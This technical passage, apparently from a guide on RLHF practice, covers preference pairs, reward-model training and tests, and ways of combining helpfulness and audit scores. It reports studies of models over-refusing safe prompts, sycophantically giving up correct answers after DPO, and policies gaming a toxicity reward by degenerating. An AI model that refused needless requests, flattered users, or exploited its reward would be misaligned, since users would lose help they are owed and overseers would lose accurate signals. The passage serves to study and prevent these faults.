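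In most projects, samples can supply the bulk of the pairs, and revisions can supply pairs for prompts where the auditor flags every sample. Experts can then concentrate on prompts where the revisions also fail.

### Pairs in which a refusal loses

A harm auditor rarely flags refusals, so on dangerous prompts the chosen answer will often be a refusal and the rejected answer a compliant one. If the dataset contains only such pairs, a policy that refuses everything fits it well. The dataset therefore also needs pairs on harmless prompts, with a full answer chosen and a refusal rejected.

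Training on the full HH-RLHF dataset can make models refuse many safe prompts. Chehbouni and colleagues trained three small, older models with SFT and then DPO, using either the whole dataset or only its helpfulness comparisons. On XSTest, the models trained only on helpfulness data refused about 0.1% of safe prompts. Those trained on everything refused 16% to 34% of safe prompts, depending on the model, and 44% to 63% of unsafe ones. Their refusal rates also varied with the group a safe prompt mentioned. One model refused 92% of safe prompts that mentioned African Americans, but only 20% of those that mentioned older people.

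The models over-refused even though about 73% of the full dataset consisted of ordinary helpfulness comparisons. One likely reason is that the helpful and harmless parts covered different subjects. Cooking and holidays were common in the helpful part, and crime and slurs in the harmless part, so the models saw few innocent questions containing alarming words. The study did not test pairs in which refusals lose, so it is only indirect evidence for using them. It also identified refusals by phrases such as "I'm sorry", so it will have counted some confused replies as refusals.

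The most useful prompts are harmless ones that resemble dangerous ones. A user might ask how to kill a frozen computer process, or which household chemicals are unsafe to mix. The chosen answer should be complete and pass the audit. If the policy seldom refuses such prompts, developers can add an overcautious instruction to get refusals, then remove that instruction from the finished pair.

Length is difficult to match here because refusals are usually short. Developers can include longer rejected answers that lecture the user or hedge without answering. On dangerous prompts, the chosen refusals can explain the problem and offer safe help, so that the chosen answer is not always the shorter one. Developers can also track the refusal rate on a separate set of harmless prompts and add more pairs that reject needless refusals if it rises.

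### Pairs for agents

An agent may take dozens of actions before it finishes or fails, so an audit verdict on the whole run does not show which action to discourage. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a method that makes preference pairs from individual steps. It uses a guardrail, an auditor that monitors an agent operating a website and marks each action pass or fail.

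For every step, the log records the action, the verdict, the reason and the state of the page. The web address, a short code computed from the page's structure, and the user's goal together identify that state. A script groups the steps by state and, within each group, pairs every passing action with every failing one. Each pair's prompt contains the screenshot, the page structure and the goal. In the book's example, the goal is to set a form's priority to high. One attempt sets the field to high and passes, while another sets it to low and fails, so the pair concerns only that field.

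Five passing and four failing actions at one state produce 20 pairs, so developers may want to limit the number of pairs per state. A changed timestamp can give two equivalent pages different codes and prevent a match. Attempts may also have reached the same page by different routes, so if the agent's prompt normally includes its earlier actions, the match should take them into account.

Verma trains a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on example runs from Claude. Such off-policy data is acceptable for SFT and DPO, but the book warns against using it in the later reinforcement learning stage as if the model being trained had produced it. Before that stage begins, the DPO model must pass the guardrail more often than the SFT model did. Because the same guardrail labelled the preference pairs, a held-out auditor should confirm the improvement.

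The simpler alternative is to use a successful run as the chosen example and a failed run as the rejected one. Most actions in a failed run may be correct, but this approach makes them less likely along with the mistake. Verma says this lowers the success rate by about 6.5% and attributes the figure to TGPO, a method for training web agents.

*TGPO* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compares its method with ordinary DPO on C-WebShop, a set of 50 shopping tasks. TGPO completed 78.6% of the tasks and DPO completed 72.1%. This difference of 6.5 percentage points does not measure how much pairing whole runs hurts performance, because both methods used labels for individual steps, and TGPO also gave more weight to pairs with a large difference in reward.

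A closer test in the same paper uses KTO, which does not need pairs. Chen and colleagues trained one version on labels for whole runs and another on labels for steps, after merging runs that passed through the same page states:

| Test set | Tasks | Whole-run labels | Step labels | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Online-Mind2Web | 300 | 27.1% | 34.4% | 7.3 points |
| C-WebShop | 50 | 72.9% | 77.6% | 4.7 points |

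Whole-run labels often contradicted one another: the same action at the same state was labelled right in one run and wrong in another. Chen and colleagues put the share of conflicting labels at 39% for Online-Mind2Web and 27% for C-WebShop. The 4.7-point difference on C-WebShop is weak evidence because it amounts to only about two tasks out of 50. Neither comparison used whole-run pairs, so these results don't show how much harm such pairs do.

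Labelling individual steps looks like the better default, although the 6.5% figure is not evidence for it. Reinforcement learning results also support it. *PTGPO* (2026) describes a method that credits individual actions by comparing runs through shared states. Removing that credit lowered performance by 19.8 points on ALFWorld, 17.5 on WebShop and 11.3 on Sokoban.

### Contradictory labels

Even well-matched pairs can have the wrong label. In *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, Song, Watson and colleagues (2026) searched for such errors in the 160,800 training pairs of HH-RLHF. For each pair, they found 15 others with similar prompts. They showed these to Qwen3.5-9B one at a time and measured how each changed the probability the model gave to the human choice recorded for the original pair. A large drop suggests that the two pairs' labels follow different rules.

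The team selected the 8,500 pairs with the most unusual results. Gemini 3.1 Pro compared each pair with the neighbour that had most lowered the probability of its label. It completed 8,485 comparisons and confirmed a contradiction in 41% of them, involving 3,873 faulty records. The faults included invented facts, needless evasions and harmful instructions preferred to refusals. In an example from the test data, a user who has been drinking asks whether it is safe to drive. The chosen answer suggests a test drive, while the rejected one recommends a bus or an Uber.

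The 41% applies only to pairs that the researchers had picked out as suspicious and compared with their most contradictory neighbours. When they did the same with a random sample of pairs, Gemini found contradictions in 32% of the comparisons. It labelled the randomly selected pair as the wrong one in about 16% of cases. That figure is a better guide to the overall error rate, but it rests on Gemini's verdicts, as no people relabelled the data. On a smaller set of test comparisons, Gemini, Llama and Claude models all gave the same verdict only 48% of the time.

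The contradictions affected training. Near the end of one pass through the data, the DPO model's implied scores agreed with 71% of the labels in a clean sample but only 41% of the labels Gemini had rejected. Training on the rest of the data had evidently taught the model to prefer the answer the label ranked lower in many of these pairs.

Repairing the labels had a modest effect. Song and colleagues reversed 2,890 labels and deleted 974 pairs for which Gemini's verdict supported neither label. Accuracy on the corrected test set rose from 69.2% to 69.8%. Deleting 8,344 suspicious pairs without using Gemini gave 69.7%. Each result comes from one full training run, so differences this small could partly reflect chance.

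Developers can check audit-made pairs in a similar way. If the auditor rejects a refund promise in one conversation and passes almost the same promise in another, comparing neighbouring prompts may expose the conflict. Scoring all of HH-RLHF took 9.7 hours on an A100 GPU, plus about 8,500 calls to Gemini. Developers should be careful about deleting unusual pairs, since a rare prompt can look anomalous only because it has no close neighbours. Song and colleagues exempted the most isolated prompts from deletion for this reason.

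### Traits that no single pair reveals

Preference pairs can also teach an unwanted habit without containing examples of it. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) studies sycophantic agreement, in which a model abandons a correct answer because the user objects. The study used the 7-billion-parameter model from OLMo 3, an open model family whose developers published the training data and intermediate versions.

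One study used 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model tested had answered correctly, and challenged each answer with 11 objections, such as "Are you sure?". The SFT model switched to a wrong answer 12.5% of the time. After DPO the rate rose to 31.6%, and it stayed about the same through the later RLVR stage.

The DPO dataset had two main parts of 125,000 pairs each. In the single-teacher part, Qwen3-32B wrote every chosen answer and the much weaker Qwen3-0.6B wrote every rejected one. In the other part, GPT-4.1 judged answers from a pool of 23 models. A further 10,000 pairs covered longer conversations. Blank and colleagues trained new versions of the SFT model on different parts of the data:

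| Training after SFT | Correct answers abandoned |
|---|---:|
| None | 12.5% |
| DPO on the full dataset | 31.6% |
| DPO on single-teacher pairs | 38.1% |
| DPO on GPT-judged pairs | 21.1% |
| DPO on single-teacher pairs with the labels swapped | 0.6% |
| SFT on the chosen answers | 21.3% |

The paper's main text gives 35% for the single-teacher run, but the ranking is the same. Swapping the labels is not a practical remedy, because it trains the policy to imitate the weaker model. Accuracy on the full set of questions fell from 56% to 39%, partly because more replies ran out of space before giving an answer.

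The pairs looked harmless. Only 11 involved a user correcting a fact, and the model did not give up a correct answer in any of them. A judge found that 5.9% of chosen answers and 6.4% of rejected ones agreed with the user's opinion, so the chosen answers were not visibly more agreeable. But the teachers behaved very differently under the same test, with Qwen3-32B giving way 13.6% of the time and Qwen3-0.6B 0.6%. Across 15 pairs of teachers, the logarithm of the ratio between their rates accounted for 76% of the variation in the trained models' rates. This fits the formula from Pan and colleagues, in which DPO amplifies whatever distinguishes the chosen answers from the rejected ones.

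Blank and colleagues used the model's activations to find the preference pairs most closely associated with sycophancy, but deleting 60,000 of them did not make the model less sycophantic. Six other preference methods, including KTO, produced at least as much sycophancy as DPO.

A check on Tülu 3 suggests that the source of the answers matters more than the use of DPO. The original Tülu 3 dataset used judged answers from many models, including the one being trained, and training on it with DPO lowered the rate from 11.4% to 7.0%. When the researchers replaced those answers with answers from the two Qwen models, the rate rose to 27.0%.

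The study covers models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and one kind of sycophancy. The increase also depended on how the user objected. When the user named a particular wrong answer, the OLMo 3 SFT model already gave way 97.5% of the time, and DPO barely changed that rate.

With audit-made pairs, the policy is most at risk of learning an outside model's unwanted habits when that model writes or revises all the chosen answers and the policy supplies all the rejected ones. An auditor that reads each answer separately could pass every chosen answer and miss a habit that shows only across many of them. Sampling both answers from the policy removes the difference in source, although the auditor's selections may still favour some unrelated trait. Before using an outside model, developers can run the same tests for sycophancy and over-refusal on it and the policy. They should repeat those tests on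 the policy after DPO, since the habit may become visible only then.

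## Training and testing the reward model

A preference pair records which answer was rejected, but not how badly it broke the standard or which rule it broke. An audit verdict often contains that information. Developers can pass some of it on to the reward model, though each method has a drawback.

### Putting audit verdicts into one score

The simplest method is to mix the audit-made pairs with the human comparisons and leave the loss unchanged. Differences in score can then still be converted into probabilities of preference. However, the loss treats a reply that gives a dangerous dose of paracetamol the same as a slightly rude one, because each counts as one lost comparison. The audit-made pairs may also be too few to have much effect. If there are 2,000 of them and 100,000 human comparisons, for example, developers may need to repeat the audit-made pairs during training.

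Developers can make severe violations count for more by requiring a larger gap between the two scores. As Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) mention in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, earlier projects added such a margin, m, to the loss:

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) - m\big)$$

Suppose the chosen answer already scores 2 points more than the rejected one. With no margin, the loss is 0.13 and the pair has little further effect on training. With a margin of 3, the loss is 1.31 and the pair pushes the scores apart about six times as hard. Adding a margin lets the scores reflect severity, but a gap between them no longer converts directly into a probability of preference. Someone also has to decide how many points each kind of violation is worth.

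Pairs and margins only compare answers, so they don't set a score that separates acceptable answers from unacceptable ones. Developers can set that threshold at zero by adding a loss for single answers, which is −log σ(r) if the answer passes the audit and −log σ(−r) if the auditor flags it. A flagged answer with a score of 2 has a loss of 2.13, so training lowers the score. This method also uses verdicts that can't form pairs, such as those on a prompt where the auditor flagged all eight samples. However, one number then has to express both helpfulness and compliance. A useless refusal that breaks no rule should score above zero, and therefore higher than an excellent answer with one violation. A separate cost model avoids this conflict.

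### A reward model with adjustable rules

All of these methods build a fixed standard into the reward model, so changing the rules means relabelling the data and retraining. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward model that takes the rules as input, along with the conversation and the answer. The model assigns probabilities to the words "safe" and "unsafe", and the logarithm of their ratio is its score in training.

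Jiang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on ordinary safe and unsafe labels and on pairs of examples with the same conversation and answer, where one example has a stricter version of a rule. The score should be higher under the lenient version by a set margin. (The paper prints the two terms in the opposite order, apparently by mistake.) A language model wrote the versions, and the researchers kept a pair only if a statistical test showed that the stricter rule flagged over 95% of what the lenient one did. When they checked 100 of the remaining pairs by hand, 85% had the intended order.

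They also varied the list of rules. For each conversation, a language model proposed one new category that would make the answer a violation and one that would not, and they changed the label to match. This helped most with unfamiliar rules. On CoSApien, a test built from such rules, the reward model scored an F1 of 94.6, compared with 81.5 without the varied lists and 86.9 for the best existing model tested.

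Deleting a rule had little effect. The reward model flagged 84.3% of BeaverTails answers that violated a single category when it had the full list, and 71.8% when that category was removed. Replacing the category with an explicit permission reduced the figure to 13.5%. Developers who relax a rule should therefore state that the content is allowed.

The score covers only safety, so for reinforcement learning Jiang and colleagues multiplied it by the score of a separate helpfulness model. Across five sets of rules, the resulting policies had the best combined scores, but under every set they were less safe and more helpful than policies trained with an ordinary instruction-tuned Llama as the safety scorer. The researchers did not specifically test whether a policy could exploit the wording of the rules.

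### Violations the auditor misses

None of these methods penalises a violation that the auditor never flags. If human raters like the violation, the reward model can learn to score it higher.

Suppose the online shop has 1,000 pairs in which one answer promises a refund and the other does not. Raters would choose the promise 60% of the time. The auditor flags 900 of the promises, and the developers mark those answers as rejected. In the other 100 pairs the raters' choices stand, so the promise wins 60 times and loses 40 times. Overall, it loses 940 of the 1,000 comparisons. A reward model that treated all promises alike would score them about 2.8 points below the honest answers, because the natural logarithm of 940/60 is 2.75.

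But the missed promises may have something in common. Perhaps they are all vague, like answer F's statement that a refund "should go through today". The reward model can then learn a separate score for vague promises. These beat the honest answers 60 to 40, so they score 0.4 points higher.

Ten times as much data would not help, because the ratio would stay the same. A margin would not help either, because it applies only to flagged answers. Absolute labels would make things worse by marking every vague promise as acceptable.

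### Tests before reinforcement learning

The most basic test is ranking error, or how often the reward model scores the rejected answer higher. Developers measure it on prompts they have held back from training, along with all their pairs. They should calculate it separately for each kind of violation, with at least some labels from people or a held-out auditor. In the refund example, the reward model would match 96% of labels made in the same way as its training labels, but rank every vague promise wrongly. As with the auditor's error rates, small categories give only rough estimates.

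Some of the reward model's apparent errors are really bad labels. Lin and colleagues sorted 512 pairs from HH-RLHF by the gap between the reward model's two scores and had GPT-4 judge each pair 12 times. Among the fifth with the smallest gaps, GPT-4 gave the same verdict every time on fewer than 40% of pairs. Among the fifth with the largest gaps, it was unanimous on more than half and agreed with the original label 83% of the time. Lin and colleagues recommend training on pairs with large, consistent gaps, which gave them better reward models and policies. That filter is riskier for audit-made pairs, because a small gap may come from either a noisy label or a reward model that has not yet learned to recognise the violation.

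To see how the scores are spread, which ranking error does not show, developers can collect an ideal answer, a poor but permitted answer and an attractive but forbidden answer to each test prompt. In the shop example, these could be B (opening a refund request), G (a bare link to the rules) and H (a guaranteed refund with a voucher). Whether G or H scores higher determines what the policy will learn when it can't yet write anything as good as B.

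A reward model can score forbidden answers below poor ones on average and still rank them higher on some prompts. Suppose poor answers average 0.5 and forbidden answers average −1. If both sets of scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and vary independently, the forbidden answer will outscore the poor one on about 14% of prompts. Developers should compare answers to the same prompt, because the usual pairwise training does not make scores comparable between prompts.

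To test whether the reward model is sensitive to length and tone, they can rewrite an answer without changing its substance and score both versions. Padding G to twice its length or adding a warm apology to H should not raise the score.

### Intended and accidental features

A larger analysis can estimate how much each feature of an answer contributes to its score. In *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 Turbo labelled the answers in HH-RLHF for 19 features. Two were targets, helpfulness and harmlessness, and the other 17 were "spoilers", such as eloquence and positive tone, which a reward model might learn by accident. Revel and colleagues used a regression to estimate how many points each feature added when the prompt and the other features stayed the same.

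One study compared two small OpenAssistant reward models, only one of which had been trained on HH-RLHF. In the model without that training, harmlessness lowered the score by 0.85 points and eloquence raised it by 1.40. In the model with it, harmlessness raised the score by 2.09 points and eloquence by 0.81. The training had evidently taught the model to reward harmlessness, but eloquence still raised the score by more than a third as much.

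The trained model scored the rejected answer higher in 26% of pairs, even though these pairs were in its training data. In 8% of pairs, the earlier model had ranked the answers correctly but the trained model did not. Mistakes in the labels may explain many of these errors. GPT-4 Turbo rated the two answers equally helpful and harmless in 73% of pairs. When it rated them differently and both reward models scored the rejected answer higher, its rating matched the human label only 34% of the time.

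To test the effect of tone, Revel and colleagues had Mistral 7B rewrite a random 1% of the pairs while preserving their meaning. The reward model's agreement with the human labels fell from 74% to 71%. Only changes in positivity had a statistically significant effect. The odds of a new error rose by 13% when the chosen answer became less positive and by 12% when the rejected answer became more positive.

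Those effects are small, and the reward models had only 435 million parameters. The method is still useful for audits, because developers can include each kind of violation as a feature in the regression. If a violation raises the score, or barely lowers it, the reward model has not learned to penalise it. The labels for this test should not come only from the auditor that supplied the training data, or the violations that auditor missed will be missing from the test too.

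### Searching for mis-scored answers

The tests so far require developers to guess which features might mislead the reward model. REFORM, which Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) introduce in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, uses the reward model's own scores to search for mistakes:

1. Train one policy on the preference data and another on the same data with the labels reversed. The first tends to write good answers and the second bad ones.
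2. Have the good policy write an answer token by token. At each step, take its five most likely tokens and choose the one that gives the unfinished answer the lowest reward, with an adjustment for fluency.
3. Have the bad policy do the same, but choose tokens that give the highest reward.
4. Keep a good answer if it scores below the original rejected answer, and a bad one if it scores above the original chosen answer.
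5. Add these answers to the training data as correctly labelled pairs and retrain the reward model from scratch.

Anyone implementing step 2 should check the sign of the fluency adjustment. As printed in the paper, the adjustment would favour unlikely tokens during the search for low-scoring answers.

Pathmanathan and Huang applied the method to the 5% of training pairs with the lowest loss, citing earlier evidence that such pairs influence training most. They report that the data grew by 10%, from 42,537 to 46,790 pairs for HH and from 73,907 to 81,297 for BeaverTails. That is exactly two new answers per selected pair, so either every new answer fooled the reward model or the counts include answers that step 4 should have removed.

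In one example, a user asks how to attack a bank's computers. The search produced a refusal with misspellings and random capitals. The reward model scored this refusal −1.2, but gave 2.1 to the dataset's rejected answer, which explained how to carry out the attack. Retraining on this pair should correct that ranking. However, the dataset's *chosen* answer also described an attack, and it scored 3.3. REFORM treats the original labels as correct, so it does not mark that answer down and can miss the same problems as the reward model.

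The search found more mis-scored good answers than random changes or prompts based on known features did. It was less thorough with bad answers. It found more of them when it considered ten or more tokens at each step, but the text became harder to read.

In the main test, a Llama model made answers longer, capitalised or repeated harmful words, or misspelled them. On average, these changes reduced accuracy less in the retrained models than in ordinary reward models, although capitalisation was an exception. The retrained models were also more robust than models trained with RRM, a method that expanded the data eightfold. The paper presents these results only in charts.

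Accuracy on unaltered pairs fell slightly, from 63.3% to 62.7% on HH and from 68.8% to 67.0% on BeaverTails. Each test set had 512 pairs, so the differences amount to about 3 and 9 pairs and could be due to chance. On BeaverTails, policies trained with the new reward model through PPO or DPO were slightly less harmful according to Gemini, with similar readability.

The reward model needed to be retrained from scratch. When Pathmanathan and Huang instead fine-tuned the existing BeaverTails reward model on only the new pairs, its accuracy on ordinary pairs fell to 51.5%, close to guessing. Adding a penalty for changing the model's internal representations raised this only to 52.3%. Developers who find a batch of errors should therefore add the corrections to the full dataset and retrain from scratch.

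### Finding prompts where the reward is uncertain

Many reward functions can fit the same comparisons, but they may score new answers differently. *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) measures these differences. The method infers the rewards that could explain a policy's answers, rather than checking the answers against a standard as its name suggests.

Bou and colleagues paired answers from a policy trained to avoid toxic language with answers from the original policy. They assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of numerical features of the text and that preferences followed the Bradley-Terry rule. They estimated a probability distribution over all plausible sets of weights rather than fitting a single set. They did this in five rounds, each starting from the previous round's result.

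Suppose half of the plausible reward functions give answer A a 90% chance of beating answer B, and the other half give it 10%. The average is 50%, but more data could show which half is right. If every function gave 50%, the average would be the same, but the answers would probably be equally good and more data would not help. The method separates these two kinds of uncertainty and uses disagreement between the functions to find prompts where the reward cannot be trusted.

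Uncertainty increased when the researchers inserted irrelevant keywords into prompts. It also had a correlation of 0.989 with distance from the training data. Such a high correlation is largely expected, because with a weighted sum of features, uncertainty grows with distance almost automatically. The correlation does not show that the rewards were wrong on the distant examples.

A reinforcement learning test gives better evidence. Policies trained with PPO on the first-round reward avoided toxic words by repeating themselves, losing the topic or stopping abruptly. Policies trained on rewards from later rounds stayed coherent and were about as non-toxic as those trained on the original toxicity classifier. The experiments used models of up to about 1 billion parameters and continuations of about 20 tokens, much smaller and shorter than those of a modern assistant.

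With a larger reward model, developers can approximate the method by training several copies on different samples of the data and comparing their scores. They can then send the prompts on which the copies disagree most to human raters before reinforcement learning starts. Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement, because if the auditor missed every vague refund promise, all the copies would probably agree on the wrong score.

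### When the reward model goes out of date

A reward model becomes less reliable as reinforcement learning moves the policy's answers away from the data the reward model was trained on, which often comes from the SFT policy.

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) explain in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* why more SFT answers would not solve the problem. A reward model can't represent human preferences exactly, so training finds the best approximation for the answers in the training data. Suppose those answers are 50 to 150 words long and raters usually prefer the longer ones. "Longer is better" may then be a good approximation, but it stops being one when the policy starts writing 400-word answers.

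The most direct remedy is to label new answers. Bai and colleagues found that weekly refreshes at Anthropic in 2022 significantly improved the policies, as judged by crowdworkers, and a comparison with dataset size held fixed supported this. The refreshes also added more high-quality answers to the data. The survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) notes that repeated human labelling is slow and expensive. An auditor can cut part of the cost, but developers need to recheck its error rates on the new answers too.

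Other methods reuse old labels. *Solving the Inverse Alignment Problem for Efficient RLHF* (Krishna and Sahoo, 2024) paused training, sampled answers from the policy and looked for pairs in HH-RLHF with a similar writing style. It fine-tuned the reward model on 2,000 such pairs before each round of PPO. After two rounds, Gemini 1.5 Pro preferred the resulting policies 53% to 59% of the time when comparing them with a policy whose reward model had trained on 2,000 random pairs.

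The comparison with a reward model trained on 75,000 pairs was less consistent. After the second round, two of the four ways of selecting pairs had a win rate of 55%, and the other two had a win rate of 41%. Krishna and Sahoo tested only GPT-2 Medium, which has 345 million parameters. Matching on style is also a weakness for audits, because a pair can resemble the policy's writing without containing the relevant violation.

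Ackermann and colleagues keep all the old pairs but give more weight to those that the current policy would be likely to produce:

$$w = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{now}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y_w \mid x)} \times \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{now}}(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

If the policy has become three times as likely to write the chosen answer and half as likely to write the rejected one, the pair gets a weight of 1.5. The weights can become extreme for long answers. A 200-token answer becomes 7.3 times as likely if each token becomes 1% more likely, so a few pairs may dominate training. Raising the weights to a power between 0 and 1 reduces this problem but makes the correction less exact.

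Ackermann and colleagues retrain the reward model with new weights after a set number of policy updates. This outperformed ordinary PPO and DPO on a summarising task and a chatbot task, and it needed no new labels. But reweighting can't provide examples of a violation that the SFT policy never produced, and it doesn't correct the auditor's mistakes.

More recent methods update the reward model and the policy together. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) alternates between the two, using new choices from a simulated rater. Versions that updated the policy directly, without a reward model, did somewhat better than training on fixed data but clearly worse than the full method. In *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026), the reward model sorts the policy's new answers into good and bad, discards the ambiguous ones and trains on the rest. This avoids the cost of labelling, but the reward model learns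 from its own judgements. If it already favours vague refund promises, this training could strengthen that preference, so the reward model would need regular checks against outside labels.

Developers also need to decide when to refresh the reward model. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) recommends tracking the distribution of scores, disagreement between checkers, and answers with unusually high rewards but little independent support. A more direct check is to measure ranking error on a small set of newly labelled pairs from the current policy. If the error is clearly higher than on the original test set, the reward model is probably out of date.

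After refreshing the reward model, developers should repeat all earlier tests and check the scale of the scores. The new scores may be more spread out, so an audit penalty of 3 points that was large enough for the old model may be too small for the new one. Developers can score the same reference answers with both models to see whether the penalty needs to change.

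## Combining the reward model's score with the audit score

If the auditor stays separate from the reward model, each answer the policy writes during reinforcement learning gets a helpfulness score from the reward model and a violation score from the auditor. Developers can then adjust the balance between them without retraining either model. They still need a rule for combining the two scores into one reward, and that rule affects which answers the policy learns to write.

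### Sums, gates and constraints

Suppose a user asks about something with both innocent and dangerous uses, and the policy samples three answers. The harmful answer explains everything. The careful answer covers the safe part and leaves out the rest. The third answer is a refusal. A weighted sum subtracts w times the audit score from the helpfulness score:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Audit score | Reward at w = 1 | Reward at w = 5 | Reward at w = 25 |
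|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmful | 3 | 0.9 | 2.1 | −1.5 | −19.5 |
| Careful | 2 | 0.1 | 1.9 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Refusal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The careful answer scores higher than the harmful one when 2 − 0.1w > 3 − 0.9w, so the weight w must be above 1.25. It scores higher than the refusal when 2 − 0.1w > 0, so w must be below 20. The range from 1.25 to 20 is wide enough for developers to find a suitable weight by trial and error.

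Now suppose the auditor wrongly gives the careful answer 0.6, perhaps because it contains alarming words. The careful answer then beats the harmful one only at weights above 3.33, and beats the refusal only at weights below 3.33. At 3.33 all three answers tie, so no weight makes the careful answer the sole winner. As developers raise the weight, they would see the policy switch from violations to refusals, with few careful answers in between. They should check how the auditor scores careful answers, because tuning the weight further will not help.

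With a gate, an answer gets its helpfulness score only if it passes the audit. At a threshold of 0.5, the careful answer gets 2 and the other two get zero. A gate has no weight to choose, and no amount of helpfulness makes up for a violation. But if the auditor gives the careful answer 0.6, all three answers get zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt.

A graded gate multiplies helpfulness by 1 minus the audit score. The rewards are then 0.3, 1.8 and 0, so the careful answer wins. It would still win, with 0.8, if the audit model mistakenly gave it a score of 0.6, whereas no weighted sum would make it win with that error. However, multiplication needs a helpfulness score with a meaningful zero, which ordinary reward models don't have. Subtracting 4 from all three helpfulness scores would not change any predicted preference, but the products would become −0.1, −1.8 and −4, and the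 harmful answer would win. Developers who multiply should first put helpfulness on a fixed scale from 0 to 1. Weighted sums don't have this problem, because the subtraction lowers all three rewards equally.

Constrained training makes the policy as helpful as possible while keeping the average audit score within a limit. With a limit of 0.2, the best policy in this example gives the harmful answer 12.5% of the time and the careful one otherwise. Developers set the limit, and the training algorithm finds the weight on the audit score. Here the weight settles at 1.25, where the harmful and careful answers get the same combined score. A limit on the average is easier to explain than a weight, but it permits some violations by design.

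If the auditor scores a careful answer as high as the harmful one, none of these rules can rank the careful answer above it, because the careful answer scores lower on helpfulness and no better on safety.

### Gates on the prompt and on the answer

*AlphaAlign* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a strict gate that depends on the prompt and on whether the answer is a refusal. Each training prompt is labelled harmful or harmless, and a program detects refusals by looking for stock phrases such as "Sorry, I can't comply" in the final answer. A refusal earns a fixed reward on a harmful prompt and loses the same amount on a harmless one. The policy also gets a format reward for reasoning about safety before it answers.

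Only answers to harmless prompts can earn a reward for helpfulness. The method samples a group of answers, subtracts the group's average helpfulness from each score and divides by the standard deviation. Answers that are not refusals keep the result if it is positive and get zero otherwise. If three answers score 4, 3 and 1 and a refusal scores 0, the average is 2 and the standard deviation is 1.58. The first two answers get 1.26 and 0.63, the third gets zero, and the refusal receives its penalty. Because negative results are set to zero, a weak answer is not penalised for its quality and still does better than a refusal.

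This design needs little labelling, because only the prompts need labels, and Zhang and colleagues report substantial gains within 200 reinforcement learning steps. But it does not check whether an answer is harmful. In the three-answer example, the refusal wins if the prompt is labelled harmful and the harmful answer wins if it is labelled harmless, so the careful answer can never win. The method suits standards where the prompt alone determines the right response. It would not stop unauthorised refund promises, because the customer's request is harmless and only the answer can break the rule.

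When OpenAI trained GPT-5, it scored each answer for safety and helpfulness, both from 0 to 1, and multiplied the two scores. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes the method. The safety score is 1 for full compliance with the written rules, 0 for a severe violation, and something in between for a minor one. The helpfulness score is high if the answer does what the user asked, or if it declines with good reasons and offers useful alternatives. Because the scores are multiplied, a severe violation gets no reward even if the answer is complete, and a helpful refusal can still get a good one.

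To test the approach, the team trained two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. One learned to comply or refuse, and the other learned to give these "safe completions". Outside reviewers compared the two models' answers to 2,000 real prompts about illicit behaviour, without seeing OpenAI's rules. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers as safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

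Across about 9,000 automatically graded prompts, the safety gain was largest where the user's intent was unclear. On plainly malicious requests about illicit activity, the safe-completion model was slightly less safe, although its failures tended to be milder. The comparison does not isolate the effect of multiplying the scores, because the two versions also learned from different example answers during SFT.

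### Rule-Based Rewards

An earlier OpenAI method uses a weighted sum but fits the weights to data. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) start with a reward model trained only on helpfulness, using data with no unsafe requests. They add an audit score built from many small checks.

Each check is a proposition, a yes-or-no statement about the answer, such as that it contains a short apology, a statement that the model cannot comply, or criticism of the user's values. Written rules specify which combination of propositions is ideal for each kind of prompt. A request for criminal advice calls for a brief refusal without judgement. A user who talks about self-harm should get a more empathetic reply that acknowledges their feelings. A harmless request calls for a full answer, even if it mentions a dangerous subject.

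The researchers split the rules up this way because language models judged single propositions more accurately than a long set of rules. The grader is a language model that reads the prompt, the answer and a proposition, then outputs "yes" or "no". The probability it assigns to "yes" is used as a number between 0 and 1. The team labelled 518 answers by hand and revised the grader's instructions until its outputs matched the labels well.

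The grader's average accuracy rose with its size, from 44% for the smallest model to 68%, 75% and 94% for progressively larger ones. The largest was comparable in size to GPT-4. These figures may be slightly too high because the researchers used the same answers to tune the instructions.

The total reward for an answer y to a prompt x is

$$R_{\mathrm{total}}(x,y) = R_{\mathrm{help}}(x,y) + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(x,y)$$

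where φ_i is the grader's probability for proposition i and w_i is its weight. Some of the φ_i combine several propositions into a class, such as "ideal" or "contains disallowed content". There are between 18 and 23 of these features, depending on the kind of prompt.

To fit the weights, the team had a model write four answers of known quality to each of about 6,700 prompts. For a prompt that called for a refusal, these were an ideal refusal, two flawed ones and an answer with the forbidden content. The weights minimise a hinge loss, averaged over pairs of answers to the same prompt:

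$$\max\big(0,\; 1 + R_{\mathrm{total}}(x, y_{\mathrm{worse}}) - R_{\mathrm{total}}(x, y_{\mathrm{better}})\big)$$

The loss is zero once the better answer leads by at least 1 point. If it leads by 0.4, the loss is 0.6, and if it trails by 2, the loss is 3. Because the total includes the helpfulness score, the fit accounts for how much that particular reward model's scores favour harmful answers. The calculation takes a few minutes on a laptop, so developers can repeat it whenever they update the reward model. About 300 prompts per category were enough.

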